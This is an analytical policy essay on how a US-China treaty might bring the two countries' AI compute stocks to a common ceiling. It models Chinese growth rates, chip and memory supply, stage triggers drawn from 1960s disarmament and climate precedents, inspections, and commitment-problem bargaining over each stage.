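The drawback of transfers for the United States is that if the agreement collapses, the transferred chips will be in Chinese data centres, whereas stored chips would still be in American warehouses. Washington might prefer to offer older models first, since they matter less for frontier training, but China might not want them. An A100 counts for about a third of an H100, so China would need about three times as many chips, and the space and electricity to run them, to reach the same official total.

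Holding flat seems the best opening path, because American owners would not have to give up chips before China has shown it will comply. Storage and transfers suit later stages or a lower common level better.

### How long the trailing power needs

If China's stock grows by the same percentage every year, a short formula gives the time it needs to reach the common level:

**T = ln(C/S) / ln(1 + g)**

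Here T is the time in years, C is the common level, S is China's starting stock, g is its yearly growth written as a decimal (0.5 for 50 percent), and ln is the natural logarithm. After T years of compound growth, a stock of S becomes S × (1 + g)^T. Setting that equal to C and taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula for T.

Suppose the United States starts with 100 units and China with 10. If the common level is 100, China has to grow tenfold. At 50 percent a year, T = ln(10) / ln(1.5) = 2.303 / 0.405, or about 5.7 years. A common level of 60 requires only sixfold growth.

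| China's yearly growth | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 8.8 | 6.8 |

The growth rate matters more than the starting count. If inspectors found that China started with 8 units instead of 10, the wait at 50 percent growth would lengthen by about half a year. If growth were 30 percent instead of 50, the wait would lengthen by three years. Counting the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise China's start from 10 units to almost 16, and China would reach 100 about a year earlier.

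Growth in the formula is net of retirements. If China retires 10 percent of its stock each year and wants to grow by 50 percent, it has to add 60 percent. ChinaTalk says its estimate of China's compute does not deduct chips that have burned out, so the starting stock may be a little lower.

### An illustrative schedule

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. China grows by 50 percent a year on both paths. On the first path, the United States holds flat at 100, which is also the common level. On the second, the common level is 60 and the United States shrinks by 10 percent a year. The same formula works for a shrinking stock, so the United States reaches 60 after ln(0.6) / ln(0.9) = 4.8 years. China reaches 60 slightly earlier, after 4.4 years.

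These are the interim ceilings at the end of each year. The world total leaves out other countries.

| Year | US, flat | China | World total | US, shrinking | China | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 1 | 100 | 15 | 115 | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| 2 | 100 | 22.5 | 122.5 | 81 | 22.5 | 103.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 33.8 | 133.8 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 106.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 50.6 | 150.6 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 116.2 |
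| 5 | 100 | 75.9 | 175.9 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

On the flat path, the world total rises 82 percent, from 110 to 200. On the shrinking path, it falls for two years and ends at 120, only 9 percent above the start. A government that wants the agreement mainly for safety should strongly prefer the shrinking path, even though better algorithms would still let a fixed stock of compute do more.

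The flat path leaves most of the change until late. After three years, the United States still has three times as much compute as China. Between the end of year 4 and the meeting point, less than two years later, China adds almost half of the common level. A missed warning in year 4 or 5 would therefore harm the United States much more than one in year 1.

With equal yearly steps, China would add 15 units a year and reach 100 in six years, with 40 units after the second year instead of 22.5. But 15 units is one and a half times its starting stock, and it could not install that much in the first year without large imports. Beijing might otherwise prefer this schedule.

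On the shrinking path, the United States would have to remove working chips, because retirements alone would not bring it under the ceiling. By the end of year 4 the ceiling is 65.6 units, and retirements would leave the country with between 84 and 97, so it would have to remove another 18 to 31. If one unit is 180,000 H100-equivalents, so that the United States starts with 18 million, that is 3.3 to 5.7 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, has about 5 million.

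The chips to be removed would cost about $50 billion to $90 billion new, compared with the $670 billion that American companies are spending on compute clusters in 2026. This estimate uses Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000 for a B300, which does the work of about 2.5 H100s. The owners would care more about the revenue from those chips than about the cost of the hardware.

The two countries may arrive at different times. If China grew by only 30 percent a year on the second path, it would have 37 units when the United States reached 60, and would need two more years to reach 60 itself. If China doubled every year, it would reach 60 after 2.6 years, when the United States would still be at 76. A schedule therefore has to specify whether the country that arrives first waits. The United States would find waiting at 60 harder to defend at home if China were far below its own ceiling.

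### Equal stocks and unequal use

By the time the two stocks are equal, the United States will have used much more compute than China since the schedule began. On the flat path, the United States stays at 100 units while China grows from 10 units at 50 percent a year, and the stocks become equal after 5.68 years. The United States will have used 568 unit-years by then, where a unit-year is one unit running for a year. China will have used the area under its growth curve, which is (100 − 10) / ln(1.5), or 222 unit-years.

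The difference of 346 unit-years equals almost three and a half years of running the full common-level stock. China would never make it up under equal ceilings, although the gap would shrink relative to the totals. Ten years after the meeting point, the totals would be 1,568 and 1,222 unit-years.

Faster Chinese growth reduces the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged:

| China's yearly growth | US unit-years when the stocks meet | Chinese unit-years | Difference |
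|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 332 | 130 | 202 |
| 50% | 568 | 222 | 346 |
| 30% | 878 | 343 | 535 |

The ratio is 2.56 to 1 in every row because both totals grow in proportion to the time the schedule takes. The shrinking path gives nearly the same ratio, since the United States would have used about 380 unit-years and China about 149 by the time both countries were at 60.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the results of past computing lose their value. According to McGuire, the computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that pace models soon become obsolete, and computing done four years ago counts for little. A cap would slow the growth of training runs, so old models and experiments would stay useful for longer. The American head start could then be worth more under the agreement than without it. This gives China a reasonable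 argument for a faster schedule, and it gives the United States a reason to care less about exactly when the stocks become equal.

### What Chinese factories can supply

The next table shows how many chips China would have to add each year to reach these growth rates, in millions of H100-equivalents, not counting replacements for retired chips. The first figure in each cell assumes baselines of 18 million for the United States and 1.8 million for China. The figure in brackets assumes baselines twice as large for both countries.

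| Year | 30% growth | 50% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (1.1) | 0.9 (1.8) | 1.8 (3.6) |
| 2 | 0.7 (1.4) | 1.4 (2.7) | 3.6 (7.2) |
| 3 | 0.9 (1.8) | 2.0 (4.1) | 7.2 (14.4) |
| 4 | 1.2 (2.4) | 3.0 (6.1) | 3.6 (7.2) |
| 5 | 1.5 (3.1) | 4.6 (9.1) | – |
| 6 | 2.0 (4.0) | 4.3 (8.7) | – |

(At 30 percent growth China needs almost three more years after these.)

The larger baselines are probably more accurate for a schedule that starts in January 2027. The 18 million figure covers chips sold up to about the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

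Huawei, China's main supplier, will produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Huawei accounts for a little over three-quarters of Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's tally, so the national total may be around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That would be enough for 60 percent growth on the smaller baseline or 30 percent on the larger one.

China may not be able to repeat the 2026 figure right away. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory stacked beside the processor, and Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect or have smuggled in since. The stockpile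 should run out in 2026.

Using Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If other Chinese makers kept their share, the country would produce roughly 1.3 million, or slightly more if some chips still used slower memory. McGuire's older projections, from December 2025, were more generous, with 2 million Huawei chips in 2027 in the median case and 4 million in the high case. At half an H100 each, those would equal 1 million and 2 million H100-equivalents.

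Chinese output in 2030 could fall anywhere in a very wide range. In a deliberately optimistic calculation, Epoch AI assumes that China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026, and concludes that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year. On the smaller baseline with 50 percent growth, China would be about 12 million short of the common level at the end of 2029, so one year of production at that rate could complete the schedule. If Chinese output stayed at 1.3 million a year, catching up would take more than twelve years on the smaller baseline and twice that on the larger.

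Growth of 30 percent a year is therefore plausible with Chinese chips alone, though 2027 would be tight. Growth of 50 percent is plausible on the smaller baseline if memory production expands as planned. On the larger baseline, it would also require imports of roughly a million H100-equivalents a year in 2027 and 2028, about what the Institute for Progress thinks the current American rule could permit. After 2028, either Chinese memory production would have to rise sharply or imports would have to increase to several million a year.

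China could not double its compute every year without American chips. McGuire describes a scenario in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in one year and 4.5 million in the next. Together with Chinese production, those chips would be enough for the first year of doubling from either baseline, but for the second year only from the smaller one. Nvidia could easily make them, since it may be producing close to 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, but the US government might not let it sell them to China.

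China has imported chips on this scale before. Blablová and Rahman report that in 2024 it legally received about one million Nvidia chips, most of them weakened to satisfy export rules, while Huawei made 200,000 of its own. China might not want to depend on American chips that heavily again. It has already refused some, including the H20, though McGuire reads that as a negotiating tactic.

Selling memory instead of finished chips might suit both sides better. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce about 11 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its domestic suppliers could provide. It calls this scenario implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Under an agreement, the trade could be legal and limited by quota. China would develop its own chip industry, and the United States could adjust the pace each year.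 China's factories would also need to make enough processors to go with the memory, which is far from certain.

Money and construction time would also hold China back. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre database, puts the cost of the Inner Mongolia complex at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $79,000 each. At that price, growing from 1.8 million to 18 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.3 trillion, or well over $200 billion a year on the 50 percent path. When McGuire compared American and Chinese cloud companies, the Americans were spending about seven times as much, which suggests that the Chinese companies spend less than $100 billion a year. Unit costs should fall as chips improve, and McGuire thinks Chinese spending is so low mainly because chips are scarce. Even so, Beijing would probably have to pay for part of the buildup.

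New buildings at the complex have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation. China would therefore have to begin many of the data centres for its third-year ceiling during the first year, and it would do so only if the schedule fixed the ceilings well ahead. Compute also arrives in jumps, as when the complex went from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents between May and August 2026 after another building opened. One building adds only about 2 percent to China's stock, so yearly ceilings could allow for such jumps without special rules.

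If the current estimates are right, domestic supply is more likely than the ceilings to limit China's growth until about 2029, unless imports increase. After that, memory production could grow fast enough for China to build well past its ceiling. On the 50 percent path, this would happen just as the American lead fell below three to one, when a violation would matter most.

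## Tying each stage to a date or a verified condition

In the worked example, China's ceiling rose every year without anyone having to approve it. A real treaty has to state what opens each new stage, who decides, and what happens if the two governments disagree. The rule for disagreements matters a great deal because a stalled schedule hurts China more. The United States keeps its lead while American compute stays flat and China waits for a higher ceiling.

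### Dates, verified acts and measured ratios

| Trigger | Example | Who can delay the next stage | If the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | China's ceiling rises on 1 January | Nobody, short of leaving or breaking the agreement | The stage opens anyway |
| Verified act | The ceiling rises once inspectors have counted the declared chips | The party that must act, by stalling, or the party that must confirm the act, by refusing | The stage stays shut unless someone else can decide |
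| Measured ratio | American cuts begin once China holds a third of the American stock | Either party, by changing its own stock or disputing the count | The stage stays shut until both accept a count |

A date is the easiest trigger to write and the hardest to obstruct, and START I relied on dates alone. But a stage tied to a date begins whether or not the parties have complied. If China shut out inspectors in the second year, its compute ceiling would still rise in the third. The United States could prevent that only by leaving the agreement, though it could still slow China's buildup in practice by withholding export licences.

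Verified acts work well as triggers when inspectors can see the result, such as chips in a rack or a crushed server. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that the other side can check. "Inspectors have counted the chips at these forty sites" could work as a trigger, but "China is cooperating" is too vague to check. Even with a concrete trigger, a government that doesn't want to move to the next stage can always call the evidence insufficient.

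Under a disarmament plan that the United States proposed in April 1962, either superpower could have used such a refusal to hold up the second stage indefinitely. The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) sets out the plan, under which all countries would disarm almost completely in three stages. A council that included the major powers would review progress during the last three months of the first stage. If a permanent member of the council objected, the stage could run for up to three more months. If the objection still stood, the question went to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. The second stage would open only if the Security Council found that everyone had met the conditions.

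Outsiders could have delayed the second stage too, because it also required every militarily significant state to have joined. A compute schedule that waited for Malaysia or the Gulf states to admit inspectors would give those states the same power to delay it.

The veto was less one-sided in 1962 than it would be for compute, since a stall would have come after both superpowers had cut their weapons by 30 percent. In a convergence schedule, a stall would leave China under a low compute ceiling. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that keep it permanently in second place. A treaty that promised equality but gave Washington a veto over every stage could have that result.

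The 1962 plan also had a good way to settle who acts first, which was to divide each year's cut into two steps. Countries would first put the weapons into depots under international supervision, and later destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. The United States could similarly put retired AI chips into sealed storage and destroy them only after China had admitted inspectors. If China did not, the chips could go back into service, so neither side would have to take an irreversible step before the other had done anything.

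A measured ratio tracks what the schedule is meant to change, but it depends on an accurate count of each side's compute. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and has to start cutting when China reaches a third of that. Starting from 10 units and growing by 50 percent a year, China would reach that level in about three years. If inspectors missed a fifth of the Chinese stock, the American cuts would start more than six months late. China would therefore want to declare every chip. If the same ratio triggered new duties for China, China would have a reason to hide chips instead.

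### The McCloy-Zorin rule

The 1962 plan followed principles worked out by the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin. The two governments submitted these principles in September 1961 as the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (United Nations, 1961). Under the statement, each stage had a time limit, but the next could begin only after a decision that countries had carried out the previous measures and inspectors had verified them. Any additional inspection arrangements for the new stage also had to be ready.

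Another of the principles required the measures to be balanced so that no state could gain a military advantage at any stage. Read strictly, this rules out convergence, because each stage improves China's position relative to the United States by design. Only equal percentage changes would keep relative strength the same, and for compute that means the fixed ratio that China would probably refuse.

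The Kennedy administration read the rule more loosely. Its plan would have cut each type of weapon by the same percentage on both sides, but it would also have brought American and Soviet armed forces down to a common level of 2.1 million people each, in three equal yearly steps. The side with more troops would have lost part of its lead each year. The administration evidently thought that convergence could be balanced, at least between two forces of broadly similar size.

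One could also defend a convergence schedule on the grounds that China never gets ahead. The United States would start with an advantage the treaty did not create, and neither country would gain a new one. This argument may be legally sound, but it is unlikely to persuade a senator who sees the American lead fall from ninety units to fifty.

An earlier American draft offers a better test. In June 1961, the United States proposed that disarmament should at no time "adversely affect the security of any State", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions*. Under that wording, China could become stronger relative to the United States as long as the United States remained secure. For compute, this mostly depends on whether Washington could detect a Chinese breakout and respond in time.

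*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused frontier AI development. The trailing country is six months behind and would take 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it resumed work in secret. With as much compute as the leader, it would take 4.4 months. Deterring cheating requires more monitoring when this time is shorter, in this case about 2.7 times as much.

Gan assumes that each country will pay for monitoring only while it costs less than the country gains from cooperating. In his example, monitoring no longer meets that condition once the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Two countries with equal compute would have a shorter catch-up time than that, and if nothing else changed, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than a third for the agreement to hold. The exact thresholds mean little because they depend on assumed national payoffs and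 an illustrative calibration. But it is hard to see how China could have ten times as much compute without being able to catch up faster.

A convergence schedule can therefore pass the June 1961 test only if inspections become more thorough as China builds. The 1962 plan would have expanded inspections zone by zone. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the total arms in each, but it could keep their exact locations secret until another country picked that zone for inspection. Once inspectors had visited a zone, it would stay open to them. By the end of the third stage, every zone would be open.

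Staged disclosure would suit China, which has more to gain from secrecy at the start. It could declare the total number of chips in each province and reveal only a few sites in the first year, in provinces that American inspectors choose. Chips are easier to move than missiles, so inspectors would also need serial numbers to check that the same chips were not counted in two provinces.

### A threshold borrowed from climate policy

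Climate negotiators faced a similar problem because countries started from very different levels of emissions. *Common but differentiated convergence (CDC)* (Höhne, den Elzen and Weiss, 2006) proposes that all countries converge on the same low level of emissions per person, but start at different times. Rich countries would start at once. A developing country would start when its emissions per person passed a set percentage of the world average, and would then have the same number of years as rich countries to reach the common level.

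As rich countries cut emissions, the world average falls, so the threshold falls too. If rich countries do nothing, the average stays high and developing countries can wait longer. Before reaching the threshold, a developing country may volunteer for a "positively binding" target, under which it can sell spare allowances if it beats the target but owes nothing if it misses.

How long developing countries could wait depended on how strict the global goal was. In the 2006 proposal, the threshold was roughly the world average for the stricter of two climate targets and 50 percent above it for the looser one. *Sharing the effort under a global carbon budget* (Höhne and Moltmann, 2009) applied the method to an 80 percent cut in world emissions by 2050, which required a threshold 22 to 35 percent below the average. A compute schedule would involve the same trade-off, because the lower the combined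 total the two powers want, the sooner China's limits have to start.

For compute, the United States could pause immediately, and China's ceilings could start once its stock passes 60 percent of the average of the two countries' stocks. The table assumes that the United States starts with 100 units and China with 10.

| What the United States does | China's stock when its ceilings start | When China gets there at 50 percent growth |
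|---|---|---|
| Holds at 100 | 43 | 3.6 years |
| Cuts by 10 percent a year | 32 | 2.8 years |
| Breaks the pause and reaches 260 | 111 | 5.9 years, if the United States then stops |

China's obligations would adjust automatically to what the United States did. If American companies kept building, China would not be bound by a ceiling that made sense only during a pause.

The climate version would need two changes. It aims for equality per person, but equal compute per person would give China about four times the American total, so the rule would have to use national stocks. China would also have to declare its chips from the first day, because otherwise nobody could tell when it had passed the threshold. It would then have the incentive described earlier to hide chips, so inspectors would have to begin work before any ceiling applied.

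Leaving China without a ceiling for the first two or three years might still be a small concession, because Chinese factories probably could not build past the ceilings before about 2029 as long as imports stayed limited. In return, the United States could ask for earlier access to those factories. It could also borrow the idea of a voluntary target and offer China additional chip imports for opening provinces ahead of schedule, with no penalty if China declined.

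### Stages in existing proposals for AI

Existing AI proposals describe what countries should do in much more detail than what would move them from one stage to the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has an appendix that sets out six stages. In the first, the United States and China issue a joint declaration, start tracking AI hardware and publish limited data about it. In the second, they open secure communication channels and exchange confidential yearly reports, including the locations and capacities of data centres. In the third, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems of superintelligence and then building it.

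Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and they give no dates or conditions for moving between stages. The two governments have already departed from the order of the stages. In September they agreed on an incident channel, which resembles a second-stage step, but they have not announced any exchange of hardware data, which belongs in the first stage. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends sharing the locations of major data centres as groundwork for later verification. That seems a sensible next step because it commits neither side to a limit.

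The draft treaty would also require a country to open a suspicious site to inspectors within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. McCloy and Zorin had agreed that inspectors should have access without a veto. If Beijing and Washington would not accept that, they could keep the right to refuse an inspection but count any refusal against the refusing country when the next stage was due.

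Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks most directly at triggers. His survey concerns a cap on the compute used for training one AI model, and asks what should have to happen before governments raise the cap. He grades possible conditions, including these four:

| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
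|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries have set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Each condition gives someone a way to interfere. If the cap ends after a fixed period, AI companies can prepare to expand as soon as it does. If the cap ends only after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident. If the cap ends only once a particular country joins the joint project, that country could keep it in place by staying out.

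Finke also reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified a condition that would end the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. A convergence schedule avoids part of this problem, since raising China's ceiling requires a count of chips but no judgment about whether AI has become safe. The two countries would have to make that judgment if they later wanted to raise the common level.

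He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would be a poor default for convergence, because the United States could keep its remaining lead by declining to extend. On the flat path from the worked example, China would have 76 units and the United States 100 at the end of the five years.

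In one scenario in the 2024 verification report, an American company develops AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war because it fears that the Americans will use this AI to build something far more powerful. The two countries then agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly, which reverses the usual assumption about who inspects whom. Scher and Thiergart suggest that China might also get access to the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

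Inspections under a convergence schedule would start almost as one-sided. With stocks of 100 and 10 units, 91 percent of the chips to inspect would be in the United States. The American share would fall to 75 percent after three years and 50 percent when the stocks became equal. American companies would therefore have Chinese inspectors in their data centres from the start, which could be harder to defend in domestic politics than the pause itself. Inspections in the United States should be technically easier, though, because a few companies own most of the chips and have sales records for them.

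### A specimen schedule in four stages

The following illustrative schedule combines dates with verified acts. It uses the flat path from the worked example, so China's ceilings at the end of the four stages are 15, 34, 76 and 100 units.

| Stage | American duty | Chinese duty | Evidence required to move on | Default if the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counting (year 1) | Stop adding compute, declare the stock in each state and open a quarter of the states | Stay under the first ceiling, declare the stock in each province and open a quarter of the provinces | Inspectors have counted the chips in the open areas, and sales records match both declarations to within 10 percent | China's ceiling does not rise |
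| 2. Early buildup (years 2 and 3) | Stay flat, put replaced chips into sealed storage, license the agreed exports and open half the states | Stay under the ceiling, admit inspectors to chip factories and open half the provinces | A full year of factory and import records matches the chips that China has installed | China gets half the planned increase |
| 3. Late buildup (years 4 and 5) | Stay flat, destroy the stored chips and open every state | Stay under the ceiling and open every province | Inspectors have visited every large declared site in both countries | China gets half the planned increase, then half the remaining gap each year |
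| 4. Common level (year 6 onwards) | Stay at or below 100 | Stay at or below 100 | Two counts a year in both countries | Both ceilings stay in force until the two governments agree to change them |

The schedule gives the United States a veto only at the end of the first stage, when no one has yet reliably counted Chinese chips. Washington would have some reason not to abuse the veto, since its own companies could not expand during a dispute.

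After that, an objection could slow convergence but not stop it. If the United States objected at every later transition and the two sides never settled a dispute, China's ceiling would be about 67 units at the end of year 6 instead of 100. It would reach 96 by the end of year 9. An objection should also carry a penalty, or Washington would have every reason to object each time. For example, American owners could lose the right to replace old chips with more efficient ones while a dispute lasted.

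The half-step would apply only if both countries had admitted inspectors but disagreed about what the inspectors found. If China had refused entry, its ceiling would not rise. If the United States had refused entry, China would get the full increase on the planned date. Both governments would know whether inspectors had been admitted, so a dispute over entry should be easier to settle than one over the count.

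None of the conditions requires proof that China has no secret data centres, because nobody could provide it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, treats sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents as detectable but warns that this figure comes from a single analysis. Ten hidden sites of that size would hold less than 1 percent of a common level of 18 million H100-equivalents. Undeclared production would matter far more, so the schedule requires a year of factory records before China's largest increases begin.

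## Keeping the leading power in the agreement as its lead shrinks

Even if inspections worked perfectly and China never cheated, the United States would have a reason to leave a convergence schedule, because its position would get worse every year that the schedule worked as planned. If it expects to regret the deal in year 6, it may prefer to break it in year 1, while it still has ten times China's compute.

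### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so in principle there is always a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states may fail to reach it. No higher authority enforces deals between states, so a state may refuse good terms if it expects the other side to break them later. This can happen even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly.

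Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, applied this reasoning to shifts in power. A rising state would like to avoid war by promising a declining one generous terms for years to come. But both sides know that the rising state can demand better terms once it is stronger, so the declining state may fight while it still has the advantage. More information does not solve this problem, and Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain of what Hitler wanted.

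A government that broke a compute agreement would more likely start a race than a war, but much the same logic applies to both. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats invasion, sanctions and counter-arming as equivalent in its model because each is a costly way to protect a country's relative power.

Powell's condition compares what each side could secure on its own with what the two could share. Let V be the total value at stake if the agreement holds, L what the leading power could secure by racing now, and T what the trailing power could secure. T′ is what the trailing power could secure one stage later. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the agreement breaks down if

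**T′ − T > V − (T + L)**

The left side is the shift in power during one stage, and the right side is what a race would destroy. In the simplest case, let Δ be the rise in the trailing power's chance of winning during the stage and d the fraction of the total value that a race destroys. The agreement then breaks down if

**Δ × (1 − d) > d**

If a race would destroy 10 percent of the value at stake, China's chances can rise by at most about 11 percentage points in one stage.

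### One large step or six small ones

The table uses each country's share of the two countries' combined compute as its chance of winning a race, which is crude but good enough to compare schedules. It follows the flat path from the worked example, on which China grows from 10 units of compute to the American 100 in about six years. It also assumes that the total value at stake is 100 and that a race destroys 10 percent of it.

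| Step | US share before and after | What the US gets by racing now | The most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90.9% → 87.0% | 81.8 | 88.3 |
| Year 2 | 87.0% → 81.6% | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| Year 3 | 81.6% → 74.8% | 73.5 | 77.3 |
| Year 4 | 74.8% → 66.4% | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Year 5 | 66.4% → 56.8% | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Year 6 | 56.8% → 50.0% | 51.2 | 55.0 |
| Equality in one step | 90.9% → 50.0% | 81.8 | 55.0 |

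In year 1, the United States would win a race with a probability of 90.9 percent and keep 90 percent of the value, so racing has an expected value of 81.8 out of 100. If it waits a year, China's chance of winning rises to 13.0 percent. Racing would then be worth 11.7 to China, which would accept no less than that in an agreement. That leaves up to 88.3 for the United States, so it should wait. If the agreement went straight to equality, waiting would leave the United States with at most 55, so it should race at once.

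All six yearly steps pass, but year 5 passes only narrowly. A path with equal losses of 6.8 points a year would be safer. On that path, China would have about 19, 29, 42, 57, 76 and 100 units at the end of years 1 through 6. It would have to add about 9 units in the first year instead of 5. On the smaller baseline, 9 units is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, while Chinese factories produce about 1.1 million a year. An American government that wanted to avoid a dangerous year 5 would therefore have reason to sell China more chips in year 1, though this would be hard to explain to Congress.

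### Why a far-sighted leader might refuse to sign

The yearly comparison omits the cumulative loss. The United States could get 81.8 by racing before the schedule starts, but it ends the schedule with 55 at most. A government that cares mainly about the long run will treat the six small losses as one large loss. Powell's condition identifies steps that are too big, but an agreement can fail even if none of its steps are.

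A slow schedule has one advantage for the leading power, which is that it keeps a larger share of compute for longer. To estimate how much this is worth, suppose that each country receives a share of each year's value equal to its share of compute, and that value a year from now counts for 10 percent less than value today. Suppose also that a race would destroy the same fraction of every later year's value. The last column shows how large that fraction must be for the United States to do better under the agreement than in a race.

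| Time until the stocks are equal | What happens without an agreement | Loss from a race that would justify signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | The United States keeps its 10-to-1 lead | 40% |
| 6 years (50 percent growth) | The United States keeps its 10-to-1 lead | 30% |
| 9 years (30 percent growth) | The United States keeps its 10-to-1 lead | 26% |
| 6 years (50 percent growth) | China catches up anyway in 10 years | 8% |

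Lengthening the schedule from one year to nine lowers the figure from 40 to 26 percent, but what would happen without an agreement matters more. If China will catch up in ten years whatever Washington does, the agreement only brings the loss forward by four years, so it is worth accepting to avoid even a mildly destructive race.

Opinions differ on which of these futures is more likely. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan, which some observers call "fast follow", to accept weaker models for about ten years while the country's chipmakers catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, predicts that the compute gap will widen instead. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of compute falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic is probably right about the next two years. After that, the gap depends heavily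 on how quickly China learns to make high-bandwidth memory, so a reasonable guess is between the 8 percent and the 30 percent.

The required loss also depends on how dangerous one thinks an AI race would be. Wasted money alone would hardly amount to 30 percent of everything at stake. Someone who thinks racing adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing control of AI would sign the agreement for that reason alone. Someone who thinks it adds 2 points would sign only if they also expected China to catch up soon.

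On the six-year schedule, a government that looked at the whole timetable would be most tempted to leave early on. The required loss stays near 30 percent for the first two years, then falls to 21 percent after year 4 and 11 percent after year 5, when little of the lead remains to save. Such a government would either leave early or stay, although one that looked only at the next step would be most tempted in year 5. If the American government kept to the pause through year 4, China would have fairly good evidence that it meant to finish.

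### If a small lead could be decisive

The analysis so far has assumed that a country with 60 percent of the compute has a 60 percent chance of winning, but AI might not work that way. Anthropic argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that AI models will increasingly help build their successors, so a lead in compute is self-reinforcing. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, treats this kind of self-improvement as central to the American debate over technology controls.

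Suppose the odds of winning depend on the fourth power of the compute ratio, so that a lead of 2 to 1 gives a 94 percent chance. On the same six-year path, the American chance of winning would still be 99 percent after three years and 94 percent after four, but would then fall to 75 percent after five and 50 percent after six. The last two steps, of 19 and 25 points, are well over the 11-point limit. Splitting the same drop into four steps would bring each just under the limit. The schedule would have to move quickly at the start, when extra Chinese chips change the odds little, and slowly at the end.

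Some shifts in power cannot be spread out. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength, like the Golan Heights. They never fight as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly, because the rising state limits each demand to what the other will just accept. But if one piece of ground, such as a mountain pass, gives a sudden advantage, the other side may fight to keep it. Powell finds that when war destroys a fraction d of the value, the jump in power has to be at least d / (1 − d) to make fighting certain. If d is 10 percent, this is the same 11 points as before.

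The balance of power might shift suddenly once a country has enough compute to automate AI research. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or how many chips it would take. If it does exist and China has not reached it, no timetable could make the shift gradual, and the parties would need a separate limit on what either country does with its chips.

As the stocks approach equality, each side also has to worry that the other will break out first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In Powell's notation, d is the share of the stakes that fighting would destroy. Suppose moving first raises a country's chance of winning by f and moving second lowers it by f. No peaceful arrangement is then stable if 2f × (1 − d) > d. If d is 10 percent, an f of 5.6 percentage points would be enough.

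Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way. The European powers of July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. By contrast, *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* warns of a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the underlying belief that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI wins. If that criticism is right, the proportional figures are closer to the truth and the last two years of the schedule are less dangerous.

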